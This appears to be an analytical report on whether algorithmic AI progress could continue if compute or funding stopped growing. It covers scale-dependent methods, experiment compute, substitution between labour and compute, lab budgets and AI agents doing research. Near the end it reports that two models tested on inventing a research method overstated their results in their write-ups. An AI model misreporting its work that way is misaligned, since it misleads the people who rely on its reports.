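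The forecaster Tom Davidson defends fast software progress on different grounds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). He accepts that growing compute inflates measured gains but argues that the effect is probably small in the figures AI companies use. Forecasters estimate r, the returns to software R&D, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. An inflated efficiency figure therefore leads them to overestimate both r and the chance that AI systems could accelerate software progress on fixed hardware.

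Davidson illustrates the bias with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that matching the 2026 model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3×.

In a freeze, the company would have had only 10²⁵ FLOP for the new model. It can find the gain it would then have made by training a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×, or about three-quarters of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale.

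The bias is this small because the company uses last year's methods as its baseline. Both models are transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. Only innovations from the past year can inflate the result, and only by as much as compute grew during that year.

More frequent measurement would reduce the bias further. Suppose that over one year a company's innovations steepen its scaling curve as much as the switch from LSTMs to transformers did, while its compute grows 5×. A single comparison at the end of the year would overstate the gain by a factor of 5^0.39, or 1.9. If the curve steepened evenly over the year, four quarterly comparisons between successive methods would overstate the gain by a factor of about 1.15 in total.

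This is a good answer to the claim that scale dependence makes rapid software progress an illusion, but it relies on Davidson's guess that rumours of 10× a year come from comparisons with recent methods. Davidson asks companies to publish the results of the constant-compute test. Estimates that pool a decade of models are still open to the objection.

Frequent measurement does not rule out the possibility that growing compute made the new methods possible. Suppose a method is slightly worse than the current one at 10²⁵ FLOP and better at 10²⁶. A company that scales up to 10²⁶ will adopt it and record the gain as software progress, while a company that stays at 10²⁵ will never have a reason to use it. Two weeks earlier, Davidson (2026) said in *Updates from METR report* that progress might be much slower without new scales of training, but counted METR's statement that it saw "no foreseeable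 bottlenecks" as evidence against this. That statement is weak evidence because METR reached its view while compute was still growing.

### What innovations are worth on fixed hardware

In a freeze, developers would keep the efficiency they already had. A frontier run would still benefit from the transformer's full advantage at that scale, but the advantage would no longer add to growth. If a freeze halved the logarithmic rate of software progress, as in Forethought's calculation, progress would slow from 3× a year to about 1.7×. About 20% of the earlier growth in effective compute would then remain, instead of 41%.

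A new scale-dependent innovation would deliver its whole gain at once. The transformer gave an efficiency gain of about 91× over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, according to Forethought. If researchers hadn't found it until 2023 and had scaled it in the Chinchilla proportions, the revised extrapolation implies that the immediate gain would have been more than 1,000×. Large jumps would therefore still be possible if compute stopped growing at a high level, but progress after each jump would depend on finding another innovation.

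While compute was growing, a single invention provided years of measured progress, but on fixed hardware researchers would need a steady supply of new ones. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and very occasionally 10×. Six improvements of 1.2× in a year would produce a gain of about 3×, but only if each provided its full 1.2× on top of the others. The small transformer experiments show that improvements can overlap, so that their combined gain is much smaller than the product of their separately measured gains.

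Developers currently prefer methods that they expect to keep working in much larger runs. If the largest run stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, they could adopt a method that outperforms the alternatives at that size even if it would underperform them at 10²⁸, and they could tune everything else for 10²⁶ too. Nobody knows how many discarded methods would become useful.

Scale dependence also affects how long a legal limit on the size of training runs would remain effective. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on growing runs, the cap would hold longer than that rate implies and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Better data and distillation could still make the cap less effective, since neither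 depends on larger runs.

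## Whether algorithmic research needs growing compute for experiments

A training method that helps equally at every scale can still take a lot of compute to find. Researchers mostly learn what works by training models, and many of the ideas they try fail. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could keep running experiments but could no longer run more each year.

A freeze in the compute available for experiments would slow algorithmic research if that research needs more compute every year to keep the same pace. Suppose a laboratory needs 100,000 chips for experiments this year. If it needs 100,000 again next year, a freeze does it no harm, even though its research takes a lot of compute. If it needs 300,000 next year, a freeze slows it down. Much of the evidence offered to show that research needs growing compute shows only that it needs a lot.

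### Branwen's objection

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that algorithmic progress depends on compute, in the LessWrong discussion of Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Another reader had argued that a permanent ban on training runs larger than today's would at best double the time to very capable AI, since algorithms had contributed about as much as compute and data. Branwen answered that comparisons of old and new models can help with forecasting but can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because compute causes algorithmic progress. Researchers use it for trial and error, which is the only way to find out which of many plausible ideas work. Branwen's example is shortcut connections, which carry a signal past some of a network's layers. Researchers had thought of them by 1989 but couldn't make use of them then. On this view, algorithmic progress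 will stagnate when compute does.

The other reader replied that algorithmic research does use lots of compute, but in many small runs rather than big ones. The Chinchilla scaling laws, for example, came mostly from training small models and extrapolating. By the time developers try a new method in a big run, they generally know how the run will turn out. A third participant was less sure, recalling that some techniques for storing a model's numbers less precisely had worked much better above a certain model size. This participant added that experiments can be small compared with the frontier and still take a tremendous amount of compute, because the frontier moves so fast.

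Branwen and the other reader were partly arguing about different events. The other reader had in mind a ban on large runs, under which chips would keep getting cheaper and small experiments would multiply. Branwen meant a halt in compute growth, which would stop the small experiments from multiplying too. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that discoveries require record-breaking runs, but it does little to show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. Branwen's argument also has a gap. It shows that research depends on experiments, but progress would stagnate on fixed compute only if the same number of experiments yielded less and less.

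### What 36 innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models their developers had built on. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the training compute of every model in the original paper and added up the results. The total was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the transformer paper, which used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the FlashAttention paper.

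Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations take a lot of hardware but very little computation. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP. Several of these calculate exactly the same result faster, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, used almost no FLOP but hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

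Among the other 27, the compute used per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval: 1.9× to 3.4×). The speed of the hardware grew 2.1× a year. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more.

The papers record how much compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. If each innovation did require 2.5 times as much compute as one from the year before, a fixed compute budget would support 60% fewer innovations each year and about 99% fewer after five years, and Branwen would be right. But people with more chips run bigger tests, and Barnett found that the researchers with the fastest hardware also used the most FLOP. With less compute, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Frontier training runs also grew 5× a year while the compute used for a typical innovation grew 2.5×,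 so an innovation's compute roughly halved each year as a share of a frontier run.

About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, which is hundreds of thousands of times less than Grok 4 took. A cap of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they could have a larger effect in future. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

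The half of the innovations that survive the caps may not account for half of the progress. They could account for much more, because they include the transformer, which fits easily under both caps and by some estimates produced most of the measured gain before 2023. If the freeze began after 2017, when researchers already had the transformer, they could account for much less than half. The catalogue weights every innovation equally, so it can't be used to estimate their share of the progress.

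The catalogue also leaves out failures. If researchers test 20 ideas for each one that works, and each test uses the same compute, an innovation takes 20 times the compute its paper reports. This matters little under a cap on each project, because every failed project had its own allowance, but with a fixed stock of chips all the failures draw on the same total. Ideas that look good in small runs and fail in large ones use especially large amounts of compute, since only a large run exposes them, and a list of methods that developers adopted omits them. The catalogue also excludes later work confirming that a method still helps at scale, so it is a better guide to the compute needed to find a good idea than to confirm it.

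### Finding large gains with small experiments

Josephson argued that the innovations that help most at scale also take a lot of compute to find and validate, which would make rapid progress on fixed hardware harder. A commenter on the post objected that this does not follow. The papers that introduced the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention, the three largest advances Josephson discusses, used final runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier. A method can help more in large runs and still show a benefit in small ones. Researchers need to be able to predict the large gain from the small experiment, and OpenAI did predict GPT-4's performance from runs 1,000 times smaller.

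The commenter conceded that these three advances are unrepresentative. Large single improvements are probably easier to spot, so researchers find them earlier and with less compute. Other gains may be harder to predict, and another commenter asked about false positives, methods that look promising in small tests and then disappoint. Josephson adds that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Forethought argues that scale-dependent innovations beat a well-tuned baseline by a wider margin in larger experiments, so researchers need less skill to notice them. At today's scale, even a poorly implemented transformer would easily beat an LSTM. More compute per experiment therefore makes discovery easier, but this doesn't show that researchers with constant compute would stop making discoveries.

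Companies with little compute also provide evidence. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which performs no better. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped advancing. But those figures cover only the final training run, and DeepSeek could learn from richer competitors. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with less compute innovate faster, because modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Those companies also attract talent with higher pay. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more chips from that of better-paid researchers.

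### Where research compute goes

Judging by their budgets, the laboratories almost certainly use a lot of compute for research. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports. The company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. Its accounts also showed $1 billion for research, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes research from training, so Epoch combined them into a total of $5 billion for research and development. The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5, cost about a tenth of that.

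*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had to disclose their costs when they listed on the stock exchange. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from a rough estimate for one video model, and without its video models the share falls to about 12%.

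The remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Denain and Wu also measured compute in dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Only one of the three companies was at the frontier. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main use of research compute.

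These shares also limit how much a developer could gain by reallocating compute during a freeze. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024 and used the chips for experiments and other research, it would have had only 11% more compute for that work. If it had also stopped serving customers, it would have had about 50% more. One forecasting team estimates that experiment compute now grows about 3× a year, and at that rate a 50% increase equals four or five months of growth. A developer can make its largest run several times larger by taking compute from experiments, but it can't expand experiments much by taking compute from final runs.

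### Substitutes and complements

When the number of experiments a laboratory can run stops growing, its researchers can try to compensate by designing tests more carefully, predicting their results in advance and abandoning bad ideas sooner. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

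Davidson and others use a standard formula in which this elasticity is constant. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, from people or AI systems, with both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, the pace of software progress is

pace = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour grows while compute stays fixed.

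| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute caps the gains from adding labour. The cap is hard to see at first, because ten times the labour gives gains between 1.8× and 4.3× in every row, and the rows differ clearly only at much larger increases. This makes σ very hard to estimate from ordinary experience. It also means that the exact value of σ matters less for a laboratory that adds some researchers while its compute is fixed than for one that adds a million AI systems.

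### Two estimates that point opposite ways

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only direct attempt to estimate σ for AI research, and it produced two answers. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. In the data, compute per employee rose 2.58% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This slope is the first estimate of σ, and it implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

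Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute of a frontier run. A FLOP had become cheaper, but frontier runs had grown so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments and labour were complements. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

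The data are too weak to support firm conclusions. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every company and year, taken from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong, because it treats the number of experiments as constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the regression's close fit (it explains 98% of the variation) is partly automatic. The estimate based on raw compute uses better data, but adjusting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if that estimate were correct.

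Better data may become available, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how laboratories allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July. Several years of such figures would allow a much better test of whether algorithmic research needs growing compute for experiments. They would also show how far AI labour competes with experiments for chips. The 2014–2024 data could not show this because Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research in those years.

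Most discussion of the two estimates concerns a software intelligence explosion, which the near-frontier version makes seem less likely, but a compute plateau is a different case. If research compute and training runs both stop growing, the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can run stays the same. That number is also assumed to have been constant in the 2014–2024 data, when software improved quickly, so in this version of the model a freeze would not slow the growth of research inputs. In the version with raw compute, a freeze would stop the growth of one input, but labour can readily replace it. Neither version implies that progress would stop on fixed hardware, although a laboratory that kept enlarging its final training runs during a freeze could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size.

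Later papers have added little evidence. Tadepalli and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) both mention experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, but they cite Whitfill and Wu for this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Before these estimates existed, sceptics of a software intelligence explosion used figures from other industries. Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research with equal weights, this figure caps the pace of progress at about six times today's, however many AI researchers are added. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI research and probably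 too pessimistic.

There are good reasons not to trust the borrowed figure for σ, the elasticity of substitution, though they give less reason to be confident in any other. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best in the company. Over longer periods, firms also learn to organise production around whatever is abundant, which pushes σ closer to 1.

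Davidson also finds an implied ceiling of less than ten times today's pace implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the system. This is an informed judgement, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Davidson's most important argument about a compute plateau is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because an algorithmic advance raises the effective compute of the experiment and of the frontier run by the same factor. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments can't be the bottleneck.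 Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen for a decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

That reply is weak because the number of near-frontier experiments at the companies doing most of the frontier research may hardly have changed. The compute used in frontier training runs grows 5× a year and the world's stock of chips grows 3.3×, so the number of frontier-sized runs the stock can support falls by about a third each year. But the leading laboratories have been taking a larger share of the stock, and with higher spending and better chips, their own compute has lately grown roughly as fast as the training runs.

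Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute severely limits progress only after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI systems could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

There is now a little experimental evidence that thinking can replace experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret machine learning experiments, and measures how efficiently they use compute. In one condition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version at its maximum setting, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the result is consistent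 with no gain, though efficiency rose with the amount of thinking across four settings. Thinking also takes compute, so in a freeze the extra thinking would help only if it saved more chip time than it used.

### A cut in compute and a halt in its growth

People who work on these questions have also guessed directly how the pace of research depends on compute. The commenter who challenged Josephson expected algorithmic progress to be about half as fast with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute. This corresponds to a pace proportional to compute to the power 0.5, or 0.43 using survey answers collected for the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasting team mentioned above estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times more experiment compute yields about 2.5 times more research effort. That is a power of 0.4, so a fivefold cut in compute would make progress 1.9 times slower.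 *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a power of 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace.

In all these estimates, compute matters a great deal but less than proportionally. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because the figures are all guesses, survey answers or modelling assumptions. If AI systems did all the research, the commenter would expect the same fivefold cut to slow progress by a factor of about 3.5, because it would reduce the number of researchers as well as experiments.

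These figures describe a cut in experiment compute, whereas a halt in its growth slows research gradually. Suppose software improves 3× a year and a laboratory suddenly loses four-fifths of its experiment compute. If this halves the pace, software improves only 1.7× a year from then on. If experiment compute had been growing 3× a year and merely stops growing, research doesn't slow at first. After a year, the laboratory has a third of the compute it would have had. If research effort scales with compute to the power of 0.4, it is then 1.6 times lower than it would have been, and 2.4 times lower after two years. The compute shortfall takes about a year and a half to reach the fivefold level of the commenter's example, and even then the laboratory has as much compute as when growth stopped.

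In the forecasting team's model, experiment compute grows 2–3× a year and human research labour grows 1.5–2×. A hundredfold increase in people writing code in parallel only about doubles research effort, so compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in effort. If experiment compute stopped growing, that part would be lost, and the pace of software progress would fall gradually over several years towards 30% of what it would otherwise have been. A laboratory whose staff also stopped growing would lose the remaining growth in effort.

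Whether progress also falls below today's rate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The record suggests that they do get harder. Experiment compute and research staff have grown enormously since the early 2010s, so if the same effort had always produced the same percentage improvement, software progress should have become many times faster. Estimates of its rate are too imprecise to rule out some acceleration, and the frontier did speed up after 2024, but they give no evidence of an increase comparable to the growth in inputs. At least part of that growth therefore seems to have been needed to keep the pace steady.

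## Researchers and research budgets under a funding plateau

While compute has grown, laboratories have also hired more researchers and bought more training data. Whether they could keep doing so during a compute plateau depends on the cause of the plateau. If chips or electricity run short while money is plentiful, a laboratory can still hire people and pay for data. If investors stop increasing their funding, the laboratory has to cover salaries, data and chips from a fixed budget.

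### A shortage of chips and a shortage of money

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year, of which $7 billion goes on compute, $2 billion on staff and $1 billion on data. It had planned to double all three next year. The table shows what it can do instead under each kind of plateau.

| | This year | Next year, chips short | Next year, funding flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $7bn | $7bn | $7bn |
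| Staff | $2bn | $4bn | $2bn |
| Data | $1bn | $2bn | $1bn |
| Total | $10bn | $13bn | $10bn |
| Computation bought | 1× | 1× | 1.49× |

The last row favours the laboratory with flat funding, because chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49× a year, so the same $7 billion buys more computation. The laboratory could instead keep its computation constant for $4.7 billion and use the other $2.3 billion to more than double its payroll. It could do this only after its existing compute contracts expired, and only if chipmakers kept improving their products while sales stagnated.

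In a chip shortage, rival laboratories would also have spare money and would want the same people, so pay would rise and the extra $2 billion for staff would fund fewer new staff than it would at current pay. If pay rose by 30%, doubling the payroll would fund only 54% more staff. The price of computing would probably rise as well.

There are signs that both chips and money are running short. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing 3–4× a year, while demand seems to be growing about 10× (summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, June 2026). In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* concluded that nearly $700 billion of capital spending that year would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Funding is also under strain. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was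 on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. The shortage in 2026 is more of chips than of money, but a shortage of money could arrive faster, because investors can change their minds much more quickly than anyone can build a chip factory.

### What laboratories spend on people

Public data on research staff are poor. Judging by Epoch AI's employee data, headcount has been growing about 1.7× a year at OpenAI and 3× at Anthropic, but these figures include non-research staff such as sales and support. The forecasting team cited above for its estimates of research effort assumes that human research labour is growing about 2× a year now and will slow to about 1.5× by 2030, unless AI systems match people before then.

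Compute takes a much larger share of the budget than salaries do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion, or 30%, covered staff and all other expenses.

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $0.7 billion, which implies total operating costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up 53% of those costs. The other $8 billion includes payroll and also the share of revenue that Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling its models, which Epoch AI's *AI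 Chip Users Documentation* describes.

Compute spending has been growing faster than headcount at both companies. It rises about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Compute spending per employee rises by roughly a third each year at Anthropic and three-quarters at OpenAI. Because chips are also getting cheaper, computation per employee has grown even faster. If hiring continued during a chip shortage, computation per employee would fall.

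### Why doubling researchers does not double progress

Researchers duplicate each other's work, especially when rival companies keep their results secret. Suppose 20 teams each pick one of 20 equally promising ideas at random. On average, they will try about 13 different ideas. Forty teams will try about 17, so doubling the number of teams covers only 36% more ideas. Teams within one company can coordinate better than if they chose at random, but they can't avoid repeating failures that their competitors never published.

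The supply of talent is limited too. If one laboratory hires a leading researcher from another, the industry gains nothing. Hiring from outside the field adds researchers, but they need training, and the best candidates probably already have offers. The forecasting team expects that having more researchers would help much less than having better ones.

Hiring more researchers also leaves fewer chips for each one. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, each researcher has 100 chips on average. If it doubles its staff during a chip shortage and can't get more chips, the average falls to 50, so researchers must run smaller experiments or wait longer to run them.

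The forecasters estimate that the combined effect is quite small. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in coders would double research effort, and they raise this to a tripling to allow for other kinds of research work. At those rates, doubling the staff adds 11–18% to research effort, while doubling experiment compute adds about 32%.

On these estimates, a funding plateau may be no worse for research than a chip shortage. If chips were frozen and money plentiful, growing the research staff 1.5–2× a year would raise research effort by roughly 10–20% a year. If funding were flat and hiring stopped, chips that improve 1.49× a year per dollar would raise it by about 17% a year. The estimates are too rough to rank the two cases, and they leave out data, which a laboratory could buy in growing amounts only if it had spare money. They do suggest that continued hiring would make up for only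 a small part of the lost growth in compute, since experiment compute growing 2–3× a year adds about 30–55% a year to research effort in the same model.

### Moving compute and money around

A laboratory that can't increase its total compute can still give more of it to research. Cutting final training runs would free up little, because they take a small share, but serving customers takes more. If Anthropic had moved all the compute that serves customers to research in 2025, its research compute would have risen by two-thirds, from $4.1 billion to $6.8 billion. But it would also have given up its revenue, around $4.5 billion that year, which a laboratory can hardly do when investors are already holding back. Anthropic may also be unable to move some of this compute, since cloud companies that sell access to its models may control the chips.

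Compute moves quickly between research projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules in August restricted work on Astra, the company's most capable model at the time. Within a week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other uses ready, though these may have been less valuable than the original ones.

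In the example above, moving money from chips to people would increase research effort only slightly, by the forecasters' estimates. Payroll is much smaller than the compute budget, so cutting compute spending by 10% would free $0.7 billion, enough for 35% more staff. The forecasters' estimates imply that the extra staff would add 5–7% to research effort and the lost compute would take away about 4%.

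Long contracts could prevent an AI company from cutting its compute spending quickly. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of money on hand. If funding stopped growing, a company in this position might have to cut hiring first while chips it had already agreed to pay for kept arriving, so its compute would plateau years after its headcount.

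### Revenue in place of investors

A lab's budget can grow while investment stays flat if its customers pay more each year. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Anthropic could therefore pay for its current operations without new investors, and expand them if revenue kept growing.

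Revenue growth is not guaranteed, however. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Revenue also depends on the research and chips it is supposed to fund, because customers spend more when models improve and serving them takes chips. A company could raise prices in a chip shortage, but it would still have to divide its chips between customers and experiments. In a funding plateau, investors may have pulled back because sales disappointed them.

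### Would better algorithms bring the money back?

Epoch AI argued that algorithmic progress will probably increase spending on AI compute, even as a share of the economy. After DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could train a strong model, many commentators expected the opposite, that companies would need fewer chips and spend less because algorithms would get more from each chip.

It gives two reasons. First, a better algorithm raises the performance a developer can expect from a training run of any given size, which makes very large runs more profitable. This applies to methods that still help at the frontier, but much less to distillation. Second, customers use AI services more when they are cheaper, including for work that people now do.

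Whether total spending rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between AI and everything else in the economy. While AI is a small part of the economy, halving its price multiplies the amount people buy by about 2^σ. If σ is 2, they buy four times as much and spending doubles. If σ is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spending falls by about 30%.

Axios calls the recent rise in spending a classic case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption. Epoch AI thinks the analogy is weak, because in most modern energy studies the extra demand is too small to cancel the savings. It relies instead on the history of computing. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American output in 2000. Spending on AI compute also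 rose more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms were improving quickly.

The argument could fail if demand for computing becomes saturated. Epoch AI suggests this was happening after the dot-com crash of 2000, when spending on computing shrank relative to the economy although computers kept getting cheaper. It expects AI to avoid saturation because AI could eventually replace labour. Labour receives about 60% of American output and computing hardware about 0.6%, which would leave room for hardware's share to increase a hundredfold.

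This is a good reason to doubt that efficiency alone would cause a funding plateau, but a weaker reason to expect efficiency to end one. AI spending has risen alongside better algorithms, but this is only a correlation. The argument also assumes that AI will soon replace much labour, which investors who had stopped increasing their funding would presumably doubt. In a chip shortage, better algorithms would make companies willing to pay more for chips, but the extra money would mostly raise chip prices until suppliers could expand.

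### AI agents as substitutes for researchers

A laboratory that can't afford more researchers might use AI agents instead. OpenAI's researchers already use them heavily. Willison (2026) describes a chart of the median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Use rose from near zero in February to about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the late jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The heaviest tenth of users each exceeded $7,000 a day. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the recent growth.

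By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth a day of human coding, the forecasters' estimate for coding labour implies that the agents would raise research effort by only about a quarter. The agents depend on people. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes the agents are meaningfully speeding up its research. Its researchers also ran more experiments in August than ever before, but the company had far more compute by then, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

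Inventing new methods is a harder test for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models a research problem that people had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the solution and had to find a method that worked as well. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully match the human method. They already knew of it, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent methods.

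This test covers a single technique, and a different one might have suited the models better. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. However, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. For now, agents look like a good substitute for extra engineers during a hiring freeze, but a poor substitute for the researchers who decide what to try.

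Agents also run on the same chips as everything else. If half of OpenAI's researchers use at least $600 of agent compute a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, average use is at least $940 a day, or about $235 million a year for every 1,000 researchers. That is around 1% of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. If use kept doubling every month, it would reach $15 billion a year after six months. The true cost to OpenAI is lower than these prices suggest, but with a fixed stock of chips, such growth would still have to stop soon, or agents would crowd out the experiments they are supposed to run.

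The cause of the plateau affects the choice between adding AI agents and hiring people. In a chip shortage, a laboratory can still hire another researcher, but it has to take computing time from another use to run another agent. When funding is flat, it has to cut spending elsewhere to pay a new salary, but cheaper chips and more efficient models would let it run more agents for the same money.

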